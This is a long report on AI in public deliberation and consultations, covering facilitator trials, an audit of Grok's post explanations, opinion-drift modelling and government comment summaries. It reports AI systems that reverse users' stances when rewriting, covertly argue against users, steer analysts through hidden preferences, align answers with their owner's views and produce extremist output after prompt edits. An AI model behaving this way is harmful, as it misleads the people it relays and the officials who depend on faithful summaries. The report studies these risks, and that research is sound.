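A Finnish trial in November 2023 did separate them. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that 671 people were randomly assigned to discuss drug and fuel policy face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform. The rest of the procedure was the same for everyone. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats, with slight differences in degree. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* that support for legalising cannabis rose and support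 for scrapping the duty on diesel fell. Gelauff and colleagues report mostly the same result from a randomised trial in Nepal, where people took part by audio only.

Of these studies, the Finnish trial was best designed to detect a moderator steering opinions on questions without a right answer, and its result is reassuring. But with only about 22 groups in each format, it could have missed a shift of a few points, and it could not have detected a bias that all three formats shared. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, had predicted that opinions would become more progressive. They may have expected this because informed people tend to move that way, or the briefings and experts may have leaned that way, and comparing moderators does not show which explanation is right.

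The trial also provides little evidence about a facilitator that writes its own messages. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues designed a newer Finnish experiment, in spring 2026, that comes closer to testing one. About 400 students discussed AI in higher education, and the researchers separately varied whether AI helped the students learn about the subject and whether it helped combine their views.

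### Why satisfaction surveys cannot certify a facilitator

In DeepMind's second experiment, participants rated their satisfaction with the outcome at an average of 4.5 out of 5, with or without a facilitator. Each had tried all three conditions, so they could compare them better than most people could. But they had discussed different charities each time, so none of them could have noticed that the Global Fund for Women did worse when a facilitator was present. That difference appears only when averages are compared across many groups.

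People are often unaware that their opinions have changed, and even those who notice cannot know what the same group would have decided without the facilitator. It helps to record opinions at several points, as Revel's experiment did. People who had first talked to a chatbot changed their minds during that conversation, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. A questionnaire about how the meeting went would not have shown this.

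Choosing facilitators by their ratings could make matters worse. Participants preferred the models that talked most and gave lower ratings to the bot that broadened the discussion. Parisi and colleagues point out that developers already use people's preferences to train and select many models. A vendor that tunes its facilitator for good ratings may produce one that is more agreeable but steers the discussion just as much.

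A convener can find out whether a facilitator steers groups only by giving some groups a different one, or none, and comparing their decisions question by question. This takes more groups than most assemblies have. If groups' allocations to a charity vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the convener would need about 52 groups in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points. With the same variation, an assembly of 200 people at 20 tables, half of them with the facilitator, could reliably detect only a shift of 12 or 13 points. The convener therefore has to test the facilitator before the assembly meets, with many more people. The test has to cover the questions the assembly will discuss, because a facilitator that doesn't affect most decisions may still shift one of them.

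## Grok on X: how one operator instruction tilts what people read

Grok is a language model that answers questions and explains posts on X (formerly Twitter). Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that developed Grok, so the vendor, the model developer and the operator all have the same owner. People argue about public questions on X, although it is not a deliberation in the full sense, because nobody convenes it and its users don't reach a decision. Grok comes between writer and reader whenever a reader asks it to explain someone else's post. xAI has published Grok's instructions for explaining posts, so an outsider can remove one line and see what changes.

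Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, starting with the more general question of whether language models preserve people's opinions when rewriting them.

### Rewriting that changes the opinion

The researchers collected Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from the web on 13 contested topics. Each text was already labelled as for or against. Nine language models improved the posts or turned the arguments into posts, under a standing instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The researchers then used software to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical texts from each side.

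Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted opinions significantly on all six topics covered by the Twitter posts. It shifted them against atheism and in favour of the other five, including feminism and legal abortion. The other models mostly shifted opinions in the same directions, though on a few topics the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results leave out rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because an author would probably refuse to post them. The researchers counted those separately, and some of the figures are large:

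| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 61% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 32% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3% | 26% | 1.2% | 15% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, reversed a post's stance less often than Gemma on most topics, but its errors were still lopsided. Larger models were not reliably better. The larger of two Qwen models turned 36 per cent of the anti-feminist posts into feminist ones, while the smaller turned 30 per cent.

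Some of these reversals are innocent misreadings of sarcasm. One person mocked the United Nations with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model took the sarcasm literally, added a mention of "new research" and ended with a hashtag calling for climate action. Most of the single-sentence arguments are plain statements, so misread sarcasm probably doesn't explain the results for them.

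The scoring software also makes mistakes. It put only 82 per cent of the original posts on feminism on the correct side, so some of the apparent reversals may be scoring errors. As a check, the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved in the expected directions. That shows the software can detect a slant, but not that it scores zero when there is none. It might rate a politer version of an angry post as more favourable simply because of its tone. Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human judges, which would help to settle this.

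The study suggests that asking each model for its own opinions and choosing a balanced model would not work well as a way for a convener to avoid the problem. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the direction of their rewrites (*r* = 0.41). For example, the models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

### One line in X's instructions

X's "Explain this post" feature gives readers context for a post in three short bullet points. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt it from the published prompt and ran it on Grok 4.1 Fast, with web and X search switched on. They used 39 pro-choice posts and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, no two from the same account. They generated five explanations of each post, which gave them 1,170 claims in total. GPT-5.4, another company's model, then judged whether each claim supported abortion, opposed it or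 did neither.

For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and only 4 per cent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok's rate of support was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts (95 per cent interval, 9 to 38). Its rate of opposition was 4 points higher for pro-choice posts.

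This difference alone would not prove that Grok was biased, because supporting evidence might have been easier to find for the claims in the pro-life posts. So the researchers removed the prompt's four content guidelines one at a time and ran the same posts again. Removing three of them made no significant difference to the imbalance. The other reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

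The evidence about the guideline is stronger than the evidence about Grok's overall bias, because the posts and the judge stayed the same and only the guideline changed. But 78 posts may be too few to detect any small bias that remains after the guideline is removed.

The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* attributes the imbalance to the words about challenging mainstream narratives. That may be right, but the researchers removed the whole line, which also asks for "based" insights. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Musk has advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the least compromised by liberal dogma. Grok may therefore have been responding to that one word of political slang. Anyone fixing the prompt would need to test the two parts separately.

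The audit covered only abortion, using posts from 2016. On another subject, the same line might have no effect or the opposite one, depending on what Grok treats as the mainstream narrative. But the example shows why reading a prompt is a poor substitute for testing it. The line doesn't mention abortion and is worded as a request for truth and objectivity, and the prompts in DeepMind's charity experiment looked just as harmless.

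### How a small slant could grow

A slight slant in one post would hardly matter if it affected only the person who read it. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence, published by Friedkin and Johnsen in 1990, to study what happens when readers then write their own posts and the same AI alters those too.

Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, they form a new opinion by averaging two things, the view they started with and the opinions they read from others:

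new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion as read

The weight *λ* measures stubbornness. The AI enters through the words "as read". If someone holds opinion *x*, other people read

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

where *v* is the position the AI treats as neutral. The closer *m* is to 1, the more faithfully the AI passes opinions on.

Suppose everyone in a group starts at 0.5, undecided, and gives a weight of 0.2 to that starting view. The AI is fairly faithful, with *m* = 0.9, but treats 0.8 as neutral. An opinion of 0.5 then reads as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. After reading one another, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They write from that new position, and the AI shifts it again.

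| Round | Opinion people hold | Opinion others read |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Eventually | 0.586 | 0.607 |

The group's opinion settles near 0.586, a shift of 0.086, which is almost three times the shift from a single pass. It stops there because people's starting views keep pulling them back, and because the AI pulls less as opinions get closer to 0.8. Anyone who checked one post at a time would find only small changes, and every member would sincerely report what they now believed.

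The general formula for how much the slant grows is

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

which here is 0.8 / 0.28, or 2.86. The result depends heavily on stubbornness. If people gave equal weight to their starting view and to what they read, the group would settle at 0.527, a smaller shift than the AI makes in a single pass. With this AI, the slant grows only if people give their starting view a weight below about 0.47.

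### Whether real groups behave this way

The example assumes that everyone reads only the AI's version of what others think, that the AI's slant never changes, and that readers accept what they see as accurate. The general formula also requires everyone to be equally stubborn and to have the same total influence on others. X doesn't meet the last condition, since some accounts have millions of followers and most have few.

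The researchers relaxed several of these assumptions in simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users. In the main comparison, 60 per cent of the simulated users had Gemma edit their posts. Average opinion still moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, in one case by 8.9 times the bias from a single pass. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side. A large multiple can also come from dividing by a very small initial bias, so it does not always mean a large change.

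The study simulated people's opinions and reactions on a real network. Other researchers have tested the original 1990 model against human groups, and their results support the basic idea that people average what they hear with what they already think. Those results don't provide evidence for the part that adds an AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that connecting their theory to real effects would require a large study of users on an actual platform.

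The model doesn't fit "Explain this post" especially well, because readers have normally seen the original post and can compare it with Grok's account. It better fits a deliberation whose members communicate only through an AI, as with the Habermas Machine. Such groups are small and their members have similar influence, but they usually stop after a few rounds. In the example, three rounds produce 63 per cent of the eventual shift, so stopping early would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

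### How far the owner can reach

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the effect of one instruction that happened to be in the prompt. People at xAI have readily rewritten such instructions for political reasons in Grok's main chatbot, which has separate prompts.

In February 2025, users discovered a change that had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer, xAI blamed an employee. That May, an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it. Neither change required retraining the model.

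Other changes followed complaints from Musk himself. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". WUSF (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's preoccupations. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, noted that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, but the sequence of complaint, promise and new answer suggests he was behind at least some of them.

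The New York Times measured the effect by giving Grok 41 standard political questions under prompts xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it ran under the May prompt, but under the July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

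The newspaper also found limits to this control. By 11 July, more than half of the chatbot's answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The later audit found that "Explain this post" favoured the pro-life side on abortion, so the same developer's products can lean in different directions on one subject.

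The changes were uneven and hard to contain. An owner can change what millions of people read overnight without being sure what the change will do. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the new instruction. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after this scandal moved the answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed it within days. By 15 July, xAI had restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

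An operator's views can also shape a model's answers without any instruction. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes xAI's admission that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it should align itself with its maker. An auditor who looked only for a biased line in the prompt would have missed this.

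xAI deserves some credit for publishing its prompts, since the audit of "Explain this post" would have been much harder without them. But Willison found that a line xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from its published history, and that staff updated the public copy by hand. The audit therefore tells us what the published prompt does. To know that the live feature works in the same way, researchers would have to collect its explanations from X itself.

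### Evidence that covert persuasion is weak

Fears about tools like Grok often rest on experiments in which a chatbot openly argues with people, and these have found large effects. In 18,978 conversations reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved opinions about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though Grok was the least persuasive of the seven.

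Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that there is little sign of such persuasion in everyday life. An experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, offers one reason. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, but the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

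Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument.

This is the best evidence against the more alarming claims about hidden influence, because it comes from weeks of ordinary use instead of a few minutes in a survey. In terms of the opinion model, if people hardly move when an AI slants what it tells them, they may be giving their starting views a weight well above 0.47, and a small slant would then fade instead of growing. With a weight of 0.9, the group in the example would move by only 0.003.

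The result is less reassuring for organised deliberation. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user happened to raise the policy, whereas people in a deliberation discuss one subject the whole time. A convener can also hold people's attention in a way a chatbot cannot, because people who have agreed to spend a weekend discussing a policy with an AI facilitator will sit through what it says.

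An AI's hidden leanings can also have strong effects when people ask it to do work for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysis specialists an AI agent to help them evaluate a policy. At four points where two methods were defensible, a coin toss had decided which one the agent would recommend. The specialists didn't know this, and followed its recommendation 86 per cent of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The study was small, and the agent argued for its choice openly, though the source of its preference was secret. But officials who ask an AI to sort 10,000 public comments are in much the same position as those specialists, and are probably less able to check the work.

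### Why relaying people is a different test

An AI that relays people's comments can distort a public debate without changing anyone's opinion, so an experiment that measures whether an AI persuades people would not detect the distortion. Suppose 1,000 people send comments on legalising marijuana, with 500 on each side, and the convener uses GPT-5.6 Luna to rewrite them more clearly. If the model reversed commenters' positions as often as it did in the tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, 74 opponents would appear as supporters and six supporters as opponents. A minister reading the rewritten comments would see 568 in favour and 432 against, even though nobody had changed their mind.

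People may also change their minds a great deal when an AI accurately passes on a good argument from the other side. Changing minds this way is one of the purposes of deliberation. If we judged only by how far opinions moved, this AI would look more dangerous than the one that misreported 80 comments.

People who read a slanted version of a neighbour's comment think they are learning what the neighbour believes, so they may not dismiss it as they could a chatbot's own argument. They may change their idea of what the community wants even if their own view stays the same. Grok's poor showing as a persuader is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its explanations. To measure that effect, researchers would need to assign some groups an AI that relays comments faithfully and others one that slants them, then check both what members thought and what they believed the others thought.

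Disclosing a chatbot's instructions can make it less persuasive, but this check may also fail here. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people saw a card before their conversation that said the chatbot would try to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label made little difference. But those instructions openly told the chatbot to persuade. A reader shown the line in X's prompt would learn that Grok was told to be truthful and objective, and might trust it more. Showing the original post next to Grok's explanation, along with a second explanation generated without that line, would be more useful.

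## Government consultations: AI summaries of what the public said

When a government asks the public for comments, the decision-makers rarely read them all. They read a summary, and language models now help write many of these. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, worked with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, on *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine uses of AI, from translation and transcription to live facilitation and policy simulation. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), the most widespread uses are "sense-making" (finding patterns in what people have submitted), chatbots that answer questions, and automatic translation.

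The researchers found their cases through desk research and warn that the findings don't generalise, so this order may not hold for governments as a whole. In one case from 2024, a tool roughly halved the time Cambridge, England, needed to analyse written answers to a consultation, but that doesn't show whether the summary was right.

### Los Angeles: from 1,289 comments to five priorities

California's Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) runs Engaged California, a state programme, in partnership with the state's Government Operations Agency and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Audrey Tang is an adviser. The first consultation was going to be about social media rules for young people, but in January 2025 wildfires destroyed parts of Los Angeles. An unpaid adviser recalls in democracy.community's *Lessons of a Small, New Democracy Tool* that the state then changed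 the subject with only weeks to go.

From March to 16 May 2025, people affected by the Eaton and Palisades fires rated the importance of ten topics and wrote comments. ODI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look for themes. Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* includes some of the prompts. In one, ODI told the model to read everything before labelling anything, then to "Identify recurring words, phrases, and sentiments that appear across multiple responses". Staff tried several wordings and focused on the answers that came up often regardless of wording.

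Keeping only themes that recur across several prompts is a sensible precaution against results that depend on a prompt's wording, but it can exclude rare concerns. If staff run five prompts and keep any theme that appears in at least four of the results, a common theme with a 95 per cent chance of appearing in each result has a 98 per cent chance of being kept. A rare theme with a 40 per cent chance of appearing in each has only a 9 per cent chance of being kept. The method also fails to catch any mistake that the model makes every time.

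At this stage, ODI let readers see the disagreement by offering the comments for download and quoting people on opposite sides of several disputes. Some wanted to keep natural gas, while others wanted every new home to be all-electric. One person thought the state should buy out homeowners and return the land to wilderness.

A group of policy specialists, disaster-relief experts and community leaders then used generative AI and their own judgement to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. That summer, participants discussed and voted on the options on Ethelo, an outside vendor's platform, which ranked them by support. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* lists the top five and what officials were doing about each:

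| Priority | Average support | Example of official action |
|---|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% | State order of March 2025 to speed up burying lines |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% | County to change its fire code so that people can rebuild during upgrades |
| Strengthen emergency communications | 86% | County ordered an outside review of alerts |
| Help people find financial support | 82% | State mortgage relief of more than $100 million |
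| Provide teams to help with permits | 82% | One-stop permit centres in the city and county |

In a newspaper article, ODI director Jeffery Marino and Carnegie scholar Micah Weinberg write that more than 900 people affected by the fires commented, weighed the 19 options and delivered a consensus plan. Participants cast 3,977 votes, an average of only 209 per option. Most of those 900 people therefore probably did not vote on a typical option, so ODI's description of "a community united" is too strong.

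An average also hides how divided people are. Average support of 82 per cent could mean that everybody was fairly keen, or that 82 people in 100 were strongly in favour and 18 strongly against. ODI plotted the individual votes on its website, so readers can check, but an official who sees only the list of five can't tell which is the case.

Some options were worded in ways that made agreement easier. In the first phase, people had argued over who should pay to restore and improve infrastructure. The winning option was to bury power lines "whenever possible", and it did not mention the cost or who would pay. Another option, which combined greater housing density with faster permits, had the least support of the options charted. People who wanted faster permits but not denser housing could not express that by voting on it. ODI had promised that this phase would deal with difficult trade-offs,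 but ranking options by support tends to push the difficult ones down the list.

### What officials did with the plan

The state told participants that reaching a consensus would let them "inform" what officials did, but it never promised to carry out the plan. Marino and Weinberg claim that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" and give burying power lines as their first example. But Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order on power lines in March 2025, months before anyone voted on the 19 options. Officials had good reasons to repair water systems and speed up permits anyway, and the published responses don't show which actions resulted from the consultation and which were already under way.

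In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025), who works for one of the programme's partners, praises the pilot for its speed and civility but recommends independent evaluation and tracking of its effects on policy. He also wants a more representative group of participants, payment for their time, and longer discussions when the stakes are high. These recommendations cover most of what the programme's critics could ask for.

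The OECD notes that researchers widely agree AI cannot fix the disconnect between public participation and decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

### An AI that applied every label

In its second consultation, the California Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks in 2025, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. ODI's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

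The team first planned to have a language model extract the solutions that employees proposed, count them and announce the most popular. But employees had written long comments that mixed several ideas with context and acronyms, and the extracted solutions were too varied to match up and count. The team gave up on ranking the solutions and organised the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead.

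Researchers read a random sample of comments and drew up the categories by hand. The model then labelled the rest, and data engineers compared its labels with the researchers', made further random checks and looked for themes that came up suspiciously often. They found that the model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it couldn't categorise. The team rewrote the definitions, added context to the prompt and labelled the last difficult cases by hand. It also recorded every prompt and model version so that someone could repeat the analysis.

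These are good checks, though ODI's account gives no error rate. They are better at catching labels the model applied wrongly than categories nobody created. Suppose the researchers read 200 of the 2,477 comments, and ten of the 2,477 raised a particular problem. The chance that none of the ten was in their sample is about (1 − 200/2,477)¹⁰, or 43 per cent. If none was, the model would have no suitable label for any of them. ODI published the labelled comments, so readers at least have a chance to notice a missing category.

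### The statewide consultation of 2026

In May 2026 Newsom opened the programme to all Californians. It asked how AI had affected people's jobs, what they expected it to do to the economy and what the government should do about it. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and a smaller group then joined live discussions. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants in total, in a state of about 39 million people.

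AI again had two roles, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. Staff could ask a language model questions about the comments as they came in, and AI helped categorise and synthesise them for the final report. A dashboard showed which regions and industries were missing, so the state could look for more participants from them.

Newsom announced the report on 13 October. Three themes had the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. None of the three is specifically about jobs. Participants may have cared more about other things, or the process of grouping and ranking their answers may have favoured broad demands over detailed ones about particular workplaces. ODI has made the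 raw data available, so an outsider could count how many people wrote about losing work and check how those comments were grouped and ranked.

The choice of model also mattered more politically in this consultation, because if the state used a commercial language model again, its developer would be subject to the rules that people were commenting on. There is no sign that a developer tampered with anything, but running the comments through models from two rival companies would be an inexpensive way to check.

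According to the governor's announcement, reproduced in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the recommendations would help guide policy and add to existing measures. One of these measures was SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers that Newsom had signed the previous year. As with the power lines, the public's priorities matched something the government had already done. It is too early to say whether they will lead to anything new.

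### Britain's Consult and a county in Kentucky

The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built Consult, a tool for analysing consultation responses, and has published the code that finds themes. A language model proposes a list of themes, officials correct it, and the model then assigns each response to the themes on the list. Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation that received more than 2,000 responses on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. In May 2025 the UK government announced that the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials.

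That is encouraging for the main themes but much less so for the rare ones. If 20 people out of 2,000 raised an unusual danger and the tool mislabelled all 20 responses, it could still be right about 99 per cent of the total. Officials who start from the model's list of themes may also be slower to notice themes that are missing from it.

Building the tool in-house keeps an outside vendor from controlling the process, and a department can inspect and change the code. But the department that asked the question also runs the tool that summarises the answers, and the tool still depends on a language model that an outside company trained.

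A consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined a summary with a vote. In early 2025 the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. In about a month, nearly 8,000 people used Polis to submit some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Volunteers screened the ideas. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that uses the company's Gemini language models, then sorted them into topics and summarised them.

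Readers can check the summary against the votes. If a model wrote that residents were united behind an idea, anyone could look up how many had voted for and against it. In the first phase in Los Angeles, people rated ten broad topics but not individual ideas, so the number who mentioned an idea was the closest thing to a measure of support for it.

The summariser still has discretion even when residents vote on ideas. The organisers in Bowling Green reported that more than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. With some 2,000 popular ideas to choose from, two honest summaries could give quite different impressions of what residents want. Residents also voted on an average of only about 130 ideas each, or 3 per cent of the list.

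### How a summary loses a minority

Weinberg gives the example of a transport plan that attracts 10,000 comments, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. Those 200 can disappear in several ways, even if the model makes no obvious mistake.

One is merging. The model might put the 200 comments in a theme called "community impact", along with 1,800 about noise and parking. The theme covers a fifth of all comments, so it is sure to appear in the report. But a short description of it will probably be about noise and parking, because nine in ten of its comments are. An auditor who checked whether each comment was in the right theme would find no errors.

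Another mistake is treating frequency as a measure of importance, because the number of people who raise a problem doesn't show how badly it would hurt them. If 200 of 10,000 commenters raise a problem affecting one neighbourhood, a 1,000-word report that divides its space in proportion to comments would give it 20 words. Yet if only 250 of the commenters live there, those 200 could be four-fifths of the people the plan affects most.

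Wording can also hide disagreement, as it did with the split over rural clinics and urban hospitals in Weinberg's healthcare story. Similarly, in Los Angeles, the experts and the AI wrote a popular option on power lines that didn't say who would pay.

Operators can reduce these losses fairly simply, by telling the model to list the distinct concerns within each theme, report support among the people most affected as well as overall, and give the numbers on both sides of a dispute. The report would be longer, and a busy minister might prefer a shorter one.

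### What DeliberationBank measured

The study that found lower scores for self-described minorities, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, also includes a broader test called DeliberationBank. The researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, on subjects from tipping to refugees. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, rated one summary and compared it with a second. They judged how well a summary represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

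The researchers trained a smaller model on these judgements and used it to score how well 18 language models summarise. Its scores run from 0 to 1, but one point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125, so small differences in score are larger than they look. The best summariser, GPT-5 Mini, scored 0.62, or about 4.0 out of 5. The worst, a very small Qwen model, scored 0.55, or 3.4.

The models' scores rose as the number of opinions they were given increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off up to the maximum of 300. So a government that receives thousands of comments shouldn't assume that a model makes good use of them all at once. Eleven of the 18 models did better on yes-or-no questions than on open-ended ones, probably because two clear positions are easier to summarise. The order of the opinions made no consistent difference, although the paper's introduction lists "order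 bias" among its findings.

The researchers asked people whether they held a minority view, and also used software to find opinions that differed in meaning from others on the same side or subject. One such opinion was that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower for representativeness, or 0.3 of a rating point, and the gap for each model was between 0.031 and 0.040. On tariffs, the gap for people who said they held a minority view was up to 0.08, or 0.6 of a point.

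Of the people who made unusual arguments or felt they were in a minority, fewer than one in ten did both. The first group often didn't realize their arguments were unusual, while the second often made fairly common but hesitant comments, such as that they weren't sure and wanted more data. So an operator who tells a model to look for rare arguments would do little for people who express common doubts hesitantly.

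Some gaps of this kind are fair. A summary of how AI has changed Americans' lives can reasonably leave out that one participant valued AI's help with brewing kombucha. The score can't distinguish that omission from the loss of a warning about a clinic or a neighbourhood. Someone has to decide which rare comments matter, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The scoring model's moderate agreement with people is hard to interpret because only one person judged each item. If people often disagree about the same summary, that would limit how closely any scoring model could match their judgments.

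### How well do human analysts do?

DeliberationBank included no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether human analysts would have treated minorities better. There is good reason not to assume they would have, since human advisers wrote the text that the housing group at the French climate convention sent back for correction, and people drew the conflicting lessons from vTaiwan's Uber poll.

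Human analysts also run out of time. Government Technology reports that ODI is helping the California Environmental Protection Agency deal with a backlog of public comments that nobody has examined. An AI summary would be an improvement for the people who wrote those comments, even if it represented them slightly less well than other people.

Still, people and models tend to fail differently. A tired analyst may skim the last hundred comments, but is unlikely to give one comment all 65 labels. Analysts working as a team may also notice a problem when they disagree, whereas a single model misses the same things in every comment. But ODI can rerun its recorded prompts on the employees' comments to look for the cause of an error, which is hard to do with a judgement an analyst made last year.

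A fair comparison of AI and human summaries would give the same comments to a model and to two teams of analysts working separately. Before they started, independent readers would read every comment and list the rare but serious concerns. Afterwards, the readers would count how many of those concerns appeared in each report. Weinberg wants governments to reject any AI tool that protects dissenting and uncommon views less well than human analysts do. To apply that rule, governments would first have to find out how many such views their own analysts leave out.

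## Rules and audits: what the law covers and what has been proposed

For now, the comparison Weinberg wants would be voluntary for governments. The European Union regulates online platforms and AI more heavily than most places, but its strictest duties apply only to services that have many users or were built to influence elections. Most deliberation tools have few users and no electoral purpose, so these duties don't cover them.

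### Duties that start at 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its most demanding rules apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is a tenth of its population (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). Companies above that threshold must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Smaller services have fewer obligations, which national authorities enforce (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

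The largest Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection had about 33,000 participants. Even a consultation that every resident of the Netherlands joined would have less than half the users needed to fall under the stricter rules.

The rules cover AI features on very large platforms such as X. The text of the Act, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, extends the risk assessment to a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems". But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the Act would apply to a slant like the one they traced to Grok's instructions. They argue that a court might not count biased wording as a systemic risk, because such wording need not be false or violate anyone's rights, and nobody has yet shown that it changes how people vote.

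They may be too pessimistic about the assessment. The Act lists harm to civic discourse separately from illegal content, and requires a company to look for foreseeable harm before anyone has proved it. But the company carries out the assessment and can conclude that one line in a prompt poses no serious risk. An auditor or regulator would then have to show otherwise.

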